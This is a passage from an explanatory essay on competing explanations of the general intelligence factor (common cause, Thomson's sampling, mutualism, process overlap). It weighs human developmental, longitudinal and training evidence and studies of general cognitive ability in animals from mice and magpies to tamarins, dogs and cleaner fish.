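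$$r_{ab} = \lambda_a \lambda_b$$

Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 on *g* therefore have a correlation of 0.4. Among people with the same *g*, the correlation would be zero. So if a proposed physical basis of *g* is correct, holding it constant should make the positive manifold disappear.

Spearman proposed that the general factor came from a "mental energy", which he never measured. Later candidates include the speed of information processing, working memory (the capacity to hold and manipulate information over a few seconds), brain size and neural plasticity. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, agree that these matter for intelligence but conclude that none is generally accepted as the single cause.

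A proposed cause of *g* has to correlate very strongly with *g* to explain most of the correlation between tests. If it correlates with *g* at $c$ and is related to the tests only through *g*, it accounts for a share $c^2$ of each correlation between tests. A proposed cause with $c = 0.5$, which would be an impressive finding for most biological measures, accounts for only a quarter. If two tests correlated at 0.4, it would account for 0.1 of that correlation, and the other 0.3 would come from other causes acting through *g*.

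Processing speed falls well short of this standard. Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, found only moderate correlations between general processing speed and what fluid-intelligence tests have in common. Working memory comes much closer, but it is hard to tell whether it influences other abilities or they influence it. In one simulation by van der Maas and colleagues, the process that most strongly influenced all the others had the highest loading on *g*. When they reversed every influence, so that this process became the one most strongly influenced by the others, it still had the highest loading.

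Neuroscientists have moved away from single quantities. The parieto-frontal integration theory ties *g* to a particular network of brain regions, while Barbey (2017), in *Network Neuroscience Theory of Human Intelligence*, looks to the layout and dynamics of brain networks. According to the Institute for Genomic Biology's *Theory: Flexibility is at the heart of human intelligence*, he proposes that the best predictor of intelligence is how the brain's wiring shifts in response to different intellectual demands. That may well be right, but a property of the whole brain's organisation could be another index. The psychologist David Geary takes the opposite approach, looking for something basic that every brain cell needs, and proposes the functioning of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. *Mitochondrial Functioning ≠ General Intelligence* replies that network models remove the need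 for any single factor of this kind.

The main objection to a common cause is that psychologists have looked for one for a century and still don't agree on what it is. They also haven't explained how *g* develops in a child or operates in a brain. A common cause could still exist and be extremely hard to find if it consisted of thousands of small influences on the general condition of the nervous system. But the theory's good fit to correlations is weak evidence for it, because rival theories fit them too.

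A common cause can operate in a population of artificial agents only if the agents differ in something that limits their performance on every task, such as sensor quality, memory size or amount of training. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* suggests that a positive manifold among language models would be closer to a causal *g* if it reflected a shared mechanism, such as the transformer, the type of neural network these models use. But a mechanism that was identical in every model couldn't explain why some models score higher than others.

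### Thomson's sampling theory

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson answered Spearman in 1916 with an explanation that needs no general cause. Suppose the mind contains a large number $N$ of small, independent elements, which Thomson called bonds, and people differ in the strength of each. One test draws on a random fraction $p$ of the elements, another on a random fraction $q$, and a person's score is the sum of the elements the test uses. The tests then have about $pqN$ elements in common. These produce the covariance, while the variances are proportional to $pN$ and $qN$, so

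$$r = \frac{pqN}{\sqrt{pN \times qN}} = \sqrt{pq}$$

If two tests each draw on 40% of 1,000 elements, each uses 400 and they share about 160. Their correlation is 160/400, or 0.4, even though the elements are all unrelated to one another.

Because $\sqrt{pq}$ equals $\sqrt{p}$ times $\sqrt{q}$, a factor analysis of such a battery would give an almost perfect general factor, with a loading of $\sqrt{p}$ for each test. This loading is also the test's correlation with the person's total over all the elements in the mind. In this theory, *g* is therefore a total, with no more causal power than a company's index score.

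A single factor fits the correlations closely only if there are many elements. With ten elements instead of 1,000, two tests that each draw four at random can share anywhere from zero to four, and their correlation typically differs from the expected 0.4 by about 0.2.

This theory is obviously right in part, since it is probably impossible to build a test that uses only one ability. The matrix puzzles in Raven's test, for instance, seem to need several. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two prominent defenders of *g*, objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, which is odd if loadings reflect how many elements a test uses. They also pointed out that scanning a visual display correlates highly with scanning one's memory, although the tasks look unrelated, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017)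 doubt that these findings are robust.

A more basic problem is that nobody has identified the elements. The theory can fit any positive correlation if we assume a suitable overlap. The overlaps also have to be large. Typical Wechsler subtests correlate at 0.42, so each would have to draw on about 42% of all the elements.

In an artificial population, sampling requires that tasks reuse the same parts of an agent and that agents differ in those parts. A change in a shared part must also usually push performance on the different tasks in the same direction. If half the shared parts helped on one task and hurt on the other, their effects would cancel and the correlation would be zero despite the overlap. (For inherited parts, this is a requirement about pleiotropy, the influence of one gene on several traits.)

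### Mutualism

Van der Maas and colleagues took their 2006 explanation from ecology. Lakes with clear water may also have more plants and more kinds of fish, because clear water helps plants, plants shelter fish, and the parts of the ecosystem benefit one another. An ecologist would attribute the correlations to these interactions rather than to a general lake quality. The researchers proposed that human abilities also correlate because they improve one another as a child develops. For instance, better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies let the child use short-term memory more efficiently.

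The growth equation is

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + \frac{a_i x_i}{K_i}\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the current level of ability $i$, $a_i$ is its growth rate, and $K_i$ is the limit it would reach on its own. The first term gives S-shaped growth towards that limit. The second term adds support from the other abilities, where $M_{ij}$ is how strongly ability $j$ supports ability $i$. The limits differ from person to person, and a person's limit in one ability is unrelated to their limit in another.

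Growth stops when $x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}x_j$. For two abilities that support each other with strength $m$, solving the pair of equations gives

$$x_1 = \frac{K_1+mK_2}{1-m^2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{K_2+mK_1}{1-m^2}$$

Each final level contains some of the other ability's limit. If the limits are independent and equally variable, the covariance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is proportional to $2m$ and the variance of each to $1+m^2$, so

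$$r = \frac{2m}{1+m^2}$$

For $m = 0.2$ the correlation is 0.38. Someone with limits of 3 and 3 ends at 3.75 in both abilities. Someone with limits of 4 and 3 ends at 4.79 and 3.96, so a higher limit in the first ability also raises the second.

The original simulations used 16 abilities and 1,000 simulated people, with every $M_{ij}$ set to 0.05. The correlations were close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data well, but the high scorers did not share a single cause of their high scores. One might have an exceptional limit for memory, another for language, and a third might have no low limits. Setting $M_{ij}$ to 0.08 within four groups of abilities and 0.02 between them produced four correlated factors, as in Carroll's hierarchy. By the equilibrium formula, though, the correlations in that version are only about 0.25 within a group and 0.13 between groups, weaker than in real test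 batteries.

Van der Maas and colleagues stress that the interactions can be weak, and that some can even be negative. But their combined effect is large in the 16-ability simulation, where each ability receives support from 15 others and the average ability ends at 12, four times the limit of 3 it would have reached by itself. The correlation is also sensitive to small changes in support. In the same equilibrium formula, a support of 0.03 gives a correlation of 0.14, 0.05 gives 0.51, and 0.06 gives 0.87. Above 0.067 the abilities grow without bound. Real development presumably has limits on growth that the equation lacks, but the model still needs a narrow range of total support to reproduce the human values, and nobody has shown independently that children's abilities lie in that range.

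Rosell-Tarragó, Cozzo and Díaz-Guilera (2018), in *A complex network framework to model cognition*, compared random, modular and very uneven networks of abilities with networks in which every ability supports every other. All produced positive correlations between abilities, but the number of factors depended on the pattern of connections.

Mutualism can operate only in artificial agents that learn or develop during their lifetimes. A robot whose genome fixes all its connections at birth has no growth period in which skills could help each other. Mutualism also requires that progress on one skill raise the level that other skills reach, and that the agents differ in at least some of their limits. If skills instead compete for a limited amount of practice, the effect of one skill on another, $m$, is negative, and a value of −0.2 gives a correlation of −0.38.

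### Process overlap and the wiring of knowledge

Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, keeps Thomson's idea that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping processes. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that Thomson treated all these processes alike, whereas Kovacs and Conway hold that tests sample general-purpose processes more often than specialised ones. The general-purpose processes are the *executive* ones that control attention, such as updating the contents of memory, inhibiting a response and shifting between rules. Because there are several, the theory treats *g* as a composite that does not correspond to any one ability.

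As a rough illustration, suppose there are ten executive processes and each test uses six of them at random. Two tests then share 60% of their executive processes on average. If executive processes account for half of the variance in each test, and the other half comes from specialised processes that differ between tests, the correlation is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3.

The theory also treats executive processes as a bottleneck, according to *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap between Working Memory Capacity and Fluid Intelligence*. Good spatial skill cannot fully make up for poor control of attention, so the two combine more like a product than a sum. For example, if a person's control succeeds on 30% of problems, raising their spatial skill from 0.6 to 0.9 raises their success rate from 18% to 27%. If their control succeeds on 90% of problems, the same improvement raises it from 54% to 81%.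 Specialised skills therefore matter more among people with good control, which is one possible reason why abilities correlate less strongly among the more able. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* counts both that pattern and the close relation between *g*, fluid reasoning and working memory among the theory's successes.

The executive processes are hard to find. Frischkorn and von Bastian reanalysed data from tasks designed to measure inhibition, shifting and the removal of items from working memory. The general factors they could relate to fluid intelligence mostly reflected processing speed. The tasks may be poor measures of executive control, as tests of inhibition in animals often are, but a theory that relies on specific processes needs evidence for them, and these results provide little.

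*The Wiring of Intelligence* (Savi, Marsman and colleagues, 2019) models a person's mind as a network of individual facts and procedures, each of which the person either has or lacks. Learning connects these items, and connected items share the same state, so a whole cluster is either known or unknown. In the simplest case, where every cluster is equally likely to be known, the correlation between two items across people equals the proportion of people in whom the two belong to the same cluster. When items have more connections within subject areas than between them, the correlations form a hierarchy with a general factor at the top.

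The model implies that chance can create lasting differences between people. Savi and colleagues illustrate this with an urn that starts with one red and one white ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The proportion of red eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between none and all, depending on chance in the first few draws. Two children with identical potential could diverge in the same way and stay different. The idea is attractive but hard to test, because nobody can list the facts and procedures in a real person's head or see which are connected. Savi, Marsman and van der Maas (2021), in *Evolving networks of human intelligence*, predict that network theories will dominate this century, which seems premature.

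Process overlap could make abilities correlate in artificial agents if most tasks used a few shared control components, such as a common memory or attention mechanism, and agents differed in the quality of those components. Giving each task its own controller would remove the overlap. The wiring model requires agents that build new skills onto old ones, with enough randomness that their networks differ.

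### Why the same correlations fit every explanation

It takes little effort to get the same number from each mechanism.

| Explanation | One way to get a correlation of 0.4 | What *g* is |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 | A cause |
| Sampling | Each test draws on 40% of the elements | The total over all elements |
| Mutualism | Two abilities with mutual support of 0.21 | A weighted sum of separate limits |
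| Process overlap | Executive processes give 60% of each test's variance, and two tests share two thirds of them | A composite of control processes |

Van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that a mutualism model in which all abilities support each other equally implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. Correlations taken at one time could not distinguish the two models, however many tests or people were included. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) notes more generally that a *g* factor can emerge from a densely connected network even if nothing in the network corresponds to it.

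Some networks of abilities produce correlations that no factor model reproduces, such as a ring in which each ability helps only its neighbours. Researchers have therefore compared how well the two kinds of model fit real test batteries. In 2017, van der Maas and colleagues found that a network fitted data from the third Wechsler adult scale better than a hierarchy with *g* at the top. However, they had dropped the connections that were not significant, which gave the network an advantage if they used the same data to choose them. The psychologist Dennis McFarland found that factor models generally fit better, and *Investigating the Structure of Intelligence Using Latent Variable and Psychometric Network Modeling* replies that he misunderstood parts of the method. These comparisons are unlikely to settle much, because both kinds of model are flexible enough to fit well.

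The explanations are also compatible with one another. The 2017 paper combines mutualism, overlapping tests, feedback from the environment and a few especially influential abilities, such as working memory, in one network. This combined model is probably closer to the truth than any one explanation alone, but it is harder to refute. According to the 2006 paper, the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with *g*. In the combined model, working memory could correlate almost perfectly with *g*, so a result that would have counted against the original theory is consistent with the new one.

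### Early childhood and brain damage

The theories differ on when the correlations should appear. A common cause could link abilities from the start, whereas in the basic mutualism model abilities begin unrelated and become correlated as they grow. The model also implies that early scores predict later ones poorly, because starting levels and growth rates don't affect the level an ability finally reaches. In a 1949 study by Nancy Bayley, test performance in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with performance at 18. This result is consistent with mutualism, but we would also expect it if infant tests are unreliable or measure something else.

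Gilles Gignac, a critic of mutualism, has found that the *g* factor is about as strong at age two and a half or three as it is later in childhood. If so, either abilities strengthen one another mostly before that age, or something else links them. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan dispute the premises of his argument. Gignac's result still seems to be a problem for the basic mutualism model, whose most distinctive prediction is that the correlations between abilities grow stronger as children develop.

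Jensen and Eysenck's third objection to sampling theory was that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the others, although tests that share many elements should suffer together. The objection is strong against Thomson's simplest version of the theory. If ten tests each use a random 40% of the elements, the chance that an element used by one test is used by none of the other nine is $0.6^9$, or about 1%, so damage to almost any element used by one test would also affect another. Sampling theory can be reconciled with such cases if most of the elements that serve one kind of task lie close together, but then the sampling is no longer random.

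Brain damage that impairs only one ability is also compatible with the other explanations. In Spearman's model, it can affect the part specific to a test, and in process overlap theory, it can affect a specialised process. In mutualism, two adult abilities correlate because of how they developed, and one may no longer depend on the other. Mutualism suggests that damage in early childhood should spread more widely than the same damage in an adult, because the injured ability would stop supporting the others. Comparing the two would be a better test than studying adult cases alone, although young brains also reorganise after injury, which would obscure the effect.

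### Following the same people over time

If abilities support one another, people who are better at one should later gain more in another. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) tested this in 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 retook the same vocabulary and matrix-reasoning tests about a year and a half later. It compared three models of the changes. In the first, both abilities changed only through *g*. In the second, reasoning helped vocabulary grow but not the reverse, which is Cattell's idea that people invest fluid ability in acquiring knowledge. In the third, each ability helped the other grow. The third model fitted far better, with a misfit of 0.000 compared with 0.107 for *g* and 0.099 for investment. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary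 and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) reported the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight, tested three times.

This is the best evidence for mutualism, but it may be an artefact of measurement error. Suppose someone has good vocabulary but a surprisingly low reasoning score. The low score is probably partly bad luck, so it will tend to rise at the next test, and vocabulary will seem to have predicted the gain. If vocabulary and reasoning truly correlated at 0.5, never changed, and were measured with a reliability of 0.8, vocabulary would still predict later reasoning with a standardised coefficient of about 0.1 after adjustment for the first reasoning score. The older sample is especially vulnerable to this problem because its scores grew so little. Average vocabulary rose by less than half a point on a test with a standard deviation of nearly eight.

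In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) make a related criticism of a newer study by Ren and colleagues (2026), who tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that associative learning and fluid intelligence reinforce each other. Sorjonen and colleagues could not obtain the original data, so they simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models to them.

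The original type of model again gave a positive effect of learning on later intelligence (0.29), but the effect of intelligence on later learning was not significant. Running the analysis backwards in time should reverse the sign of a real effect, but the coefficients stayed positive (0.24 and 0.27). A model of simple change scores gave effects near zero, and a model with no direct influence between the abilities fitted the data well.

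The criticism convincingly shows that these data can't establish mutual reinforcement, but not that reinforcement is absent. The null result from the change-score model is not decisive, because children who already score high tend to gain less. Failing to adjust for starting scores can hide a real benefit as easily as adjusting for them can create a false one.

A different kind of longitudinal question is whether abilities rise and fall together *within* a child. Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structure and Change*, examined this in four studies of Greek-speaking children. In one, they tested children three times, a year apart, from a starting age of six to eleven. The correlations between tasks were very stable, but the children who improved broadly in the first year were not the ones who improved broadly in the second. In another, children aged five to seven had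 30 sessions of attention training, and the trained processes were much less closely linked within a child over time than they were across children. The paper concludes that *g* as measured across people is only very weakly related to how an individual develops. (Two of the four studies extend two real waves of testing with model-generated ones, so the other two deserve more weight.)

These results count against the simple idea that a single rising quantity raises all of a child's abilities together. They don't clearly support mutualism either, since abilities that support one another should show some linkage within a child. Measurement noise makes both conclusions less certain because it shrinks the correlations between changes in scores. When a test has a reliability of 0.8 and scores on two occasions correlate at 0.7, the reliability of the change between them is only 0.33.

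### What training should do

An experiment that raises one ability and measures the others avoids many of these problems. The explanations also predict different amounts of transfer from the improved ability to the others, even when they imply the same correlations, such as about 0.5 between all tests in a battery.

Under sampling theory, training that strengthened everything one test uses should improve a second test by half as much if the second test uses half of those elements. In the 16-ability mutualism model, raising the limit of one ability lifts each of the others by only about 17% as much. Training that raised an ability's current level without raising its limit would have no lasting effect, because the ability would drift back to its old equilibrium. If there is a common cause, training could transfer fully if it changes *g*, or not at all if it changes only the part specific to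 the test.

Training one ability often improves others only slightly, and only related ones, as van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge. This counts against sampling theory unless training mostly strengthens elements that no other test uses, and the calculation for ten tests suggests there would be few of those. Process overlap theory can explain weak transfer more easily, because training could improve a specialised process without improving the executive ones. Weak transfer is compatible with both mutualism and a common cause, because mutualism predicts small gains across many abilities, which an experiment could easily miss, and a common cause predicts no gains in other abilities when training leaves *g* unchanged.

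## Whether other animals show the same correlation

Humans are only one species, so a positive manifold found only in humans could be an accident of their evolutionary history. Other species provide more cases, though not independent ones, because related species inherited much of their nervous systems from the same ancestors. But a correlation in mice or magpies can't come from language or schooling.

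The best overall estimate comes from Poirier and colleagues, who combined 555 correlations between pairs of tasks. The average was 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. Animals that do well on one task tend to do slightly better on others. Performance on one task predicts about 3% of the variance in performance on another, compared with 18% for the average Wechsler correlation of 0.42.

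The evidence covers few species. In *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*, Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023) obtained figures on a first factor from the same data set for eleven species: mice, rats, dogs, chimpanzees and seven kinds of bird. After they removed overlapping samples, about three quarters of the individuals were mice.

### How a weak correlation gives a large first factor

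The original studies often seem to give stronger evidence of a general factor than an average correlation of 0.185 would suggest, because most of them report the share of variance that the first component explains. If every pair of tasks correlates at 0.185, the first component explains 35% of the variance with five tasks and 39% with four, close to the 40% that researchers usually quote for humans.

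As before, the last column gives the highest average correlation that each share allows, which makes the studies easier to compare.

| Animals | Number tested | Measures | First component | Ceiling on average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpies (2018) | 46 | 4 | 65% | 0.53 |
| Guppies | 80 | 3 | 57% | 0.36 |
| Pigeons, without reaction time | 22 | 4 | 44–45% | 0.25–0.27 |
| Mice | several experiments | 5 | 38–43% | 0.22–0.29 |
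| Magpies (2024) | 36 | 4 | 41% | 0.22 |
| Pigeons, with reaction time | 22 | 5 | 36% | 0.20 |
| Cleaner fish | 69 | 3 | 38.5% | 0.08 |

The mice and the cleaner fish have similar shares, but the mice could have an average correlation about three times as high. (The guppy figure comes from a model that adjusts for some of the noise in the scores, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.)

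### Mice and birds

Mice provide the most data, and Matzel's group repeatedly found positive correlations. Other mouse studies are less clear. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, the 2024 magpie study by Grace Blackburn and colleagues, describes an experiment that tested 60 mice on six cognitive measures and two measures of stress and activity. Four of the eight components had eigenvalues above 1. One reflected stress, and two cognitive tasks loaded on each of the other three, which suggested three separate abilities. But keeping components with eigenvalues above 1, known as Kaiser's rule, typically retains about half of them even when the measures are unrelated, so four out of eight is better evidence of weak correlations than of three distinct abilities.

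The two magpie results in the table come from the same wild population. The 2018 study used four physical tasks. Blackburn and colleagues used three physical tasks: learning which shade of a colour marked the food, remembering which of eight wells held cheese, and choosing the larger number of cheese strands. They added a social task, in which the bird watched a person hide food and then searched for it. The six correlations between these four tasks ranged from −0.06 to 0.18. These are Kendall's rank correlations, which usually run lower than ordinary ones. The social task loaded mainly on a second component, with a loading of 0.90.

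Blackburn and colleagues also shuffled the scores 10,000 times. The tasks' average loading on the first component was 0.61 in the real data, just above 0.58, the top of the 95% range for the shuffled data. They tentatively concluded that magpies have two separate cognitive domains. Because only one task was social, they couldn't tell whether it differed from the others because of its social content or for some other reason.

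At least one of the physical tasks was probably very noisy, and scores that mostly reflect lucky guesses can't correlate strongly with anything else. The magpies searched for the cheese no better than chance one day and two days after training, and did better only on the third day. Earlier work on the same population had found that spatial memory scores weren't repeatable over the long term.

In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Flaim and Blaisdell gave pigeons four touchscreen tasks. The birds had to learn arbitrary pairs of pictures, adapt when the rewarded colour kept switching, remember a colour for up to eight seconds, and peck a lit circle quickly. The memory task gave separate scores for how well a bird distinguished the colours and how fast it forgot them. Several correlations between scores were negative, and neither of the two components had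 positive loadings for every score.

Flaim and Blaisdell had reason to doubt the reaction-time task, because they couldn't separate a pigeon's decision time from its movement time. Without that task, every loading on the first component was positive, and the average correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.22 in the data from midway through training. But picture pairs loaded at only 0.16 to 0.25, and two of the three remaining measures came from the same memory task. Whether pigeons seem to have a general factor therefore depends on including or excluding the reaction-time task.

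Tests on song sparrows produced two factors, and some tasks didn't load on the first. Flaim and Blaisdell suggest that low reliability from year to year may explain this. In the figures that Woodley of Menie and colleagues collected, the first factor explains 38.5% of the variance, which looks much like the human result. But one can't tell from that percentage alone whether there is a second factor or whether every task loads on the first.

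In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2019) gave pheasants problems in which they learned which of two colours signalled food and then learned the reverse. One factor explained 36% of the variance. Although the problems were similar, the correlations between them were weak, except for a strong one between learning a colour pair and learning its reversal. Van Horik and colleagues also found that 26 of 45 correlations in three other animal studies were below 0.25. Those studies typically had fewer than 20 animals, and with 20 animals a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant.

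### Monkeys and dogs

*General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) reports how 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, performed on an unusually broad set of 11 tasks. These included reaching around a transparent barrier, telling numbers apart, following a hidden object and extracting food from a puzzle. The tasks' loadings on a general factor ranged from 0.25 to 0.54, so the factor explained 6% to 29% of the variance in each task. Multiplying the loadings for each pair of tasks gives an average correlation of about 0.12.

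In Banerjee and colleagues' model, each loading is the square root of a share of variance, which can't be negative, so the model would have given positive loadings for any data. This weakens the evidence they stress, which is that all the loadings were positive and their credibility intervals excluded zero.

Their other test, which is more informative, used each monkey's estimated general ability to predict which of two monkeys would do better on a task. The predictions were right 64.5% of the time. The right comparison is about 60%, rather than the 50% expected from random guessing, because each monkey's estimate already includes its result on the task in question. In simulations with unrelated tasks, only 2.4% of data sets exceeded 64.5%. The tamarins therefore probably have a weak general factor, though it may look weaker than it is because some of the tasks had low reliability.

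For dogs, the evidence depends partly on the method of analysis. Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, explain that most earlier studies found several separate abilities and no general one. But these studies had rotated their factors, which makes them easier to interpret, and had usually done so in a way that forces the factors to be uncorrelated. This rules out a general factor above them. One earlier study of border collies, by Arden and Adams, did find some evidence of a general factor, but it used only three tasks, one of them unreliable.

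Bognár and colleagues tested 129 dogs on seven tasks, such as following a pointing hand, getting food out of a toy and finding the opening of a box. They found a hierarchy with a common factor at the top, which they regard as only a statistical construct so far. The dogs included 59 mixed-breed animals and members of 33 breeds, and their ages ranged from under three to over fourteen. This variety makes correlations easier to detect, but some of them may reflect breed differences or ageing.

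### A fish without a general factor

Aellen, Burkart and Bshary reported the clearest negative result in *No evidence for general intelligence in a fish*, a study of cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish on coral reefs. They tested wild-caught females on learning a reversed rule, swimming around a barrier, choosing between quantities and eating a less preferred food first. A fifth task was too hard for the fish.

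The analysis of the first three tasks gave components that explained 38.5%, 32.8% and 28.7% of the variance, and the quantity task loaded negatively on the first. The first eigenvalue for the 69 fish was 1.16, whereas three unrelated tasks would give about 1.2 by chance in a sample of that size.

Woodley of Menie and colleagues reanalysed the data and reported a general factor after all. They averaged each fish's ranks on the tasks and correlated every task with that average. All the correlations were positive, and the factor explained 29.9% of the variance with three tasks and 19.3% with four.

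But a task tends to correlate with any average that includes it. With three unrelated tasks, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, with the average of all three, and the "factor" explains 33% of the variance. With four, it explains 25%. The fish's figures are lower than both. The loadings imply an average correlation between tasks of about −0.05 in the first analysis and −0.08 in the second. The reanalysis therefore supports the original conclusion.

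Woodley of Menie and colleagues also found that the fish's factor was not significantly weaker than the average across 12 other species. They compared the square roots of the shares of variance, which were 0.44 for the fish and 0.54 for the other species. Four uncorrelated tasks would have given 0.50, which is closer to 0.54 and so even less likely to differ significantly from it.

Their doubts about the data are more persuasive. Scores varied much less on the quantity task than on the others, which makes correlations hard to detect, and the sample included only females. Still, with 69 fish, the average correlation over six pairs of tasks would typically be off by only about 0.05 by chance. A true average of 0.185 would be surprising, unless the scores were even noisier than those in other animal studies.

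Aellen and colleagues suggested that the small brains of cold-blooded animals may lack room for the structures that integrate different abilities. But Prentice and colleagues found positive correlations between three learning tasks in 80 guppies, which is evidence against this as a general rule for cold-blooded animals.

### How repeatable animals' scores are

Woodley of Menie and colleagues make a better argument against the low average correlation of 0.185, which they attribute to unreliable tasks. Correcting for this noise would raise the average, but how far depends heavily on the reliability assumed. The corrected average would be 0.25 with a reliability of 0.75, 0.37 with a reliability of 0.5, and 0.62 with a reliability of 0.3.

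Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues (2018), in *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, gathered 44 studies of 25 species to find out how consistently animals perform on cognitive tasks. They distinguished *temporal* repeatability, which is consistency on the same task at different times, from *contextual* repeatability, which is consistency across different tasks that supposedly measure the same ability. Both were low, with averages between 0.15 and 0.28.

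The contextual figure means that tasks meant to measure the same ability correlate only about as well as tasks meant to measure different ones. The pheasant results fit this pattern, and so do tests of inhibitory control, in which Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues (2018) found no clear sign of a common ability. A weak correlation between a memory test and an inhibition test is therefore poor evidence that memory and inhibition are separate abilities.

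Woodley of Menie and colleagues recommend that meta-analyses combine the share of variance explained by a general factor instead of individual correlations. This doesn't solve the problem of noise, because that share is calculated from the same noisy correlations. They point out that an average score across several tasks is more reliable than a score on any one of them, but averaging improves each animal's score without removing the noise from the correlations.

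Testing the same animals many times helps separate stable differences between them from noise. For *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, Manuel Bohn and colleagues tested 43 apes in a German zoo in 28 rounds over two phases, with rounds two weeks apart within each phase. The tasks were following a person's gaze, inferring from a rattle which cup held food, inferring it from the silence of the other cup, choosing the larger of two amounts, and, in the second phase only, waiting for a larger reward. Reliability was about 0.75 for most tasks and 0.47 for choosing amounts. Stable differences between the apes accounted for more than three quarters of the variance that wasn't noise.

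Bohn and colleagues then estimated the correlations between these stable differences. In the first phase, the only substantial correlation was between choosing amounts and inferring from silence. In the second phase, they found this correlation again, along with four more. Gaze following was mostly unrelated to the other tasks, as the social task was in magpies.

This is some of the best evidence for shared variation in animals, because noise no longer hides it, but the sample combined chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. The orangutans appeared to do best on the non-social tasks and worse on gaze following, the social task. That difference alone could make the non-social tasks correlate with one another and not with gaze following. Bohn and colleagues were reluctant to interpret differences between the species because the study included only five orangutans.

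### Motivation, age and similar tasks

Boldness, like hunger, can raise correlations without any shared cognitive ability, because a bold animal approaches every new apparatus sooner. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* (2025) notes that such influences are especially hard to control in the field. Samples of wild birds can also be biased, because bolder birds are easier to test.

Researchers can check whether differences in traits such as body size or motivation explain the correlation. The magpie study measured body mass, foraging effort, foraging efficiency and the time a bird took to approach the apparatus, and none of them predicted performance. Repeated testing also averages out temporary changes in hunger or attention, but it can't remove lasting differences. An ape that is always more attentive than the others will do better on every task in every round, and Bohn and colleagues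 mention attentiveness and motivation as possible explanations for their correlations. A factor produced by either would differ from a shared ability to reason or remember, though whether to call it intelligence is partly a matter of definition.

Age is another shared cause of scores on different tasks. Flaim and Blaisdell's pigeons were between 1 and 18 years old. By the end of training, age correlated at −0.47 with learning picture pairs and at −0.56 with speed, and the two tasks correlated at 0.46. Holding age constant reduces that correlation to about 0.28. Age also correlated at 0.83 with previous test experience, so it is hard to tell which of the two mattered. Selection can't act on a correlation that exists only because some animals are older than others, since offspring don't inherit their parents' age.

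A battery can also contain too little variety. Van Horik and colleagues interpret their pheasant factor as associative learning, the ability to connect a cue with a reward, because all their tasks required it. Many other animal tasks also require learning where food is or what it is under. Blackburn and colleagues review research indicating that most tasks in mouse batteries may rely on spatial cognition. Similar tasks should correlate even in a species with no general ability, so a more varied set would probably lower the already low average of 0.185.

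Noise makes the correlations between tests look too weak, while differences in motivation and age, and the use of similar tasks, make them look too strong. Nobody has measured all these effects in the same animals, so we don't know whether the upward or downward bias is larger. The true average correlation seems likely to be between 0.2 and 0.5 for the species tested so far, but this is a rough guess.

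### Differences between species

The comparisons so far have mostly been between individuals of the same species. Researchers can also compare species, by giving each one a row in the score table with its average on every task and checking whether species that do well on one task do well on the rest. They sometimes write the resulting general factor as a capital *G*.

The evidence for *G* comes mainly from primates. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) combined many experiments and ranked primate genera (groups of closely related species) on a single scale. Banerjee and colleagues report that this ranking correctly predicted 85% of comparisons between genera, while a ranking of individual tamarins correctly predicted 64.5% of comparisons between them. They infer that primate groups differ much more in general ability than tamarins do. This is plausible, but the two percentages are only roughly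 comparable, because the rate expected by chance depends on how many tasks each animal or genus attempted.

Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, go further and conclude that *G* was the main target of selection during the evolution of primate intelligence. Other primate data conflict with this conclusion. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, describe a study in which Schmitt and colleagues gave long-tailed macaques and olive baboons the same physical and social tasks. The differences between the two species were specific to particular kinds of task, and a general factor couldn't explain them. Schmitt and colleagues thought that earlier studies had found otherwise because they used fewer tasks and didn't test every species in the same way. But a comparison of only two species can't rule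 out *G* across primates as a whole.

A correlation between species averages doesn't imply one within a species. Suppose three species average 2, 5 and 8 on a memory task and the same on a social task. The averages correlate perfectly, but each species could consist of individuals who are one point above its average on one task and one point below on the other, so that the correlation within every species is −1. If the species instead average 8, 5 and 2 on the social task, the averages correlate at −1, even if the individuals within each species who are better at one task are always better at the other.

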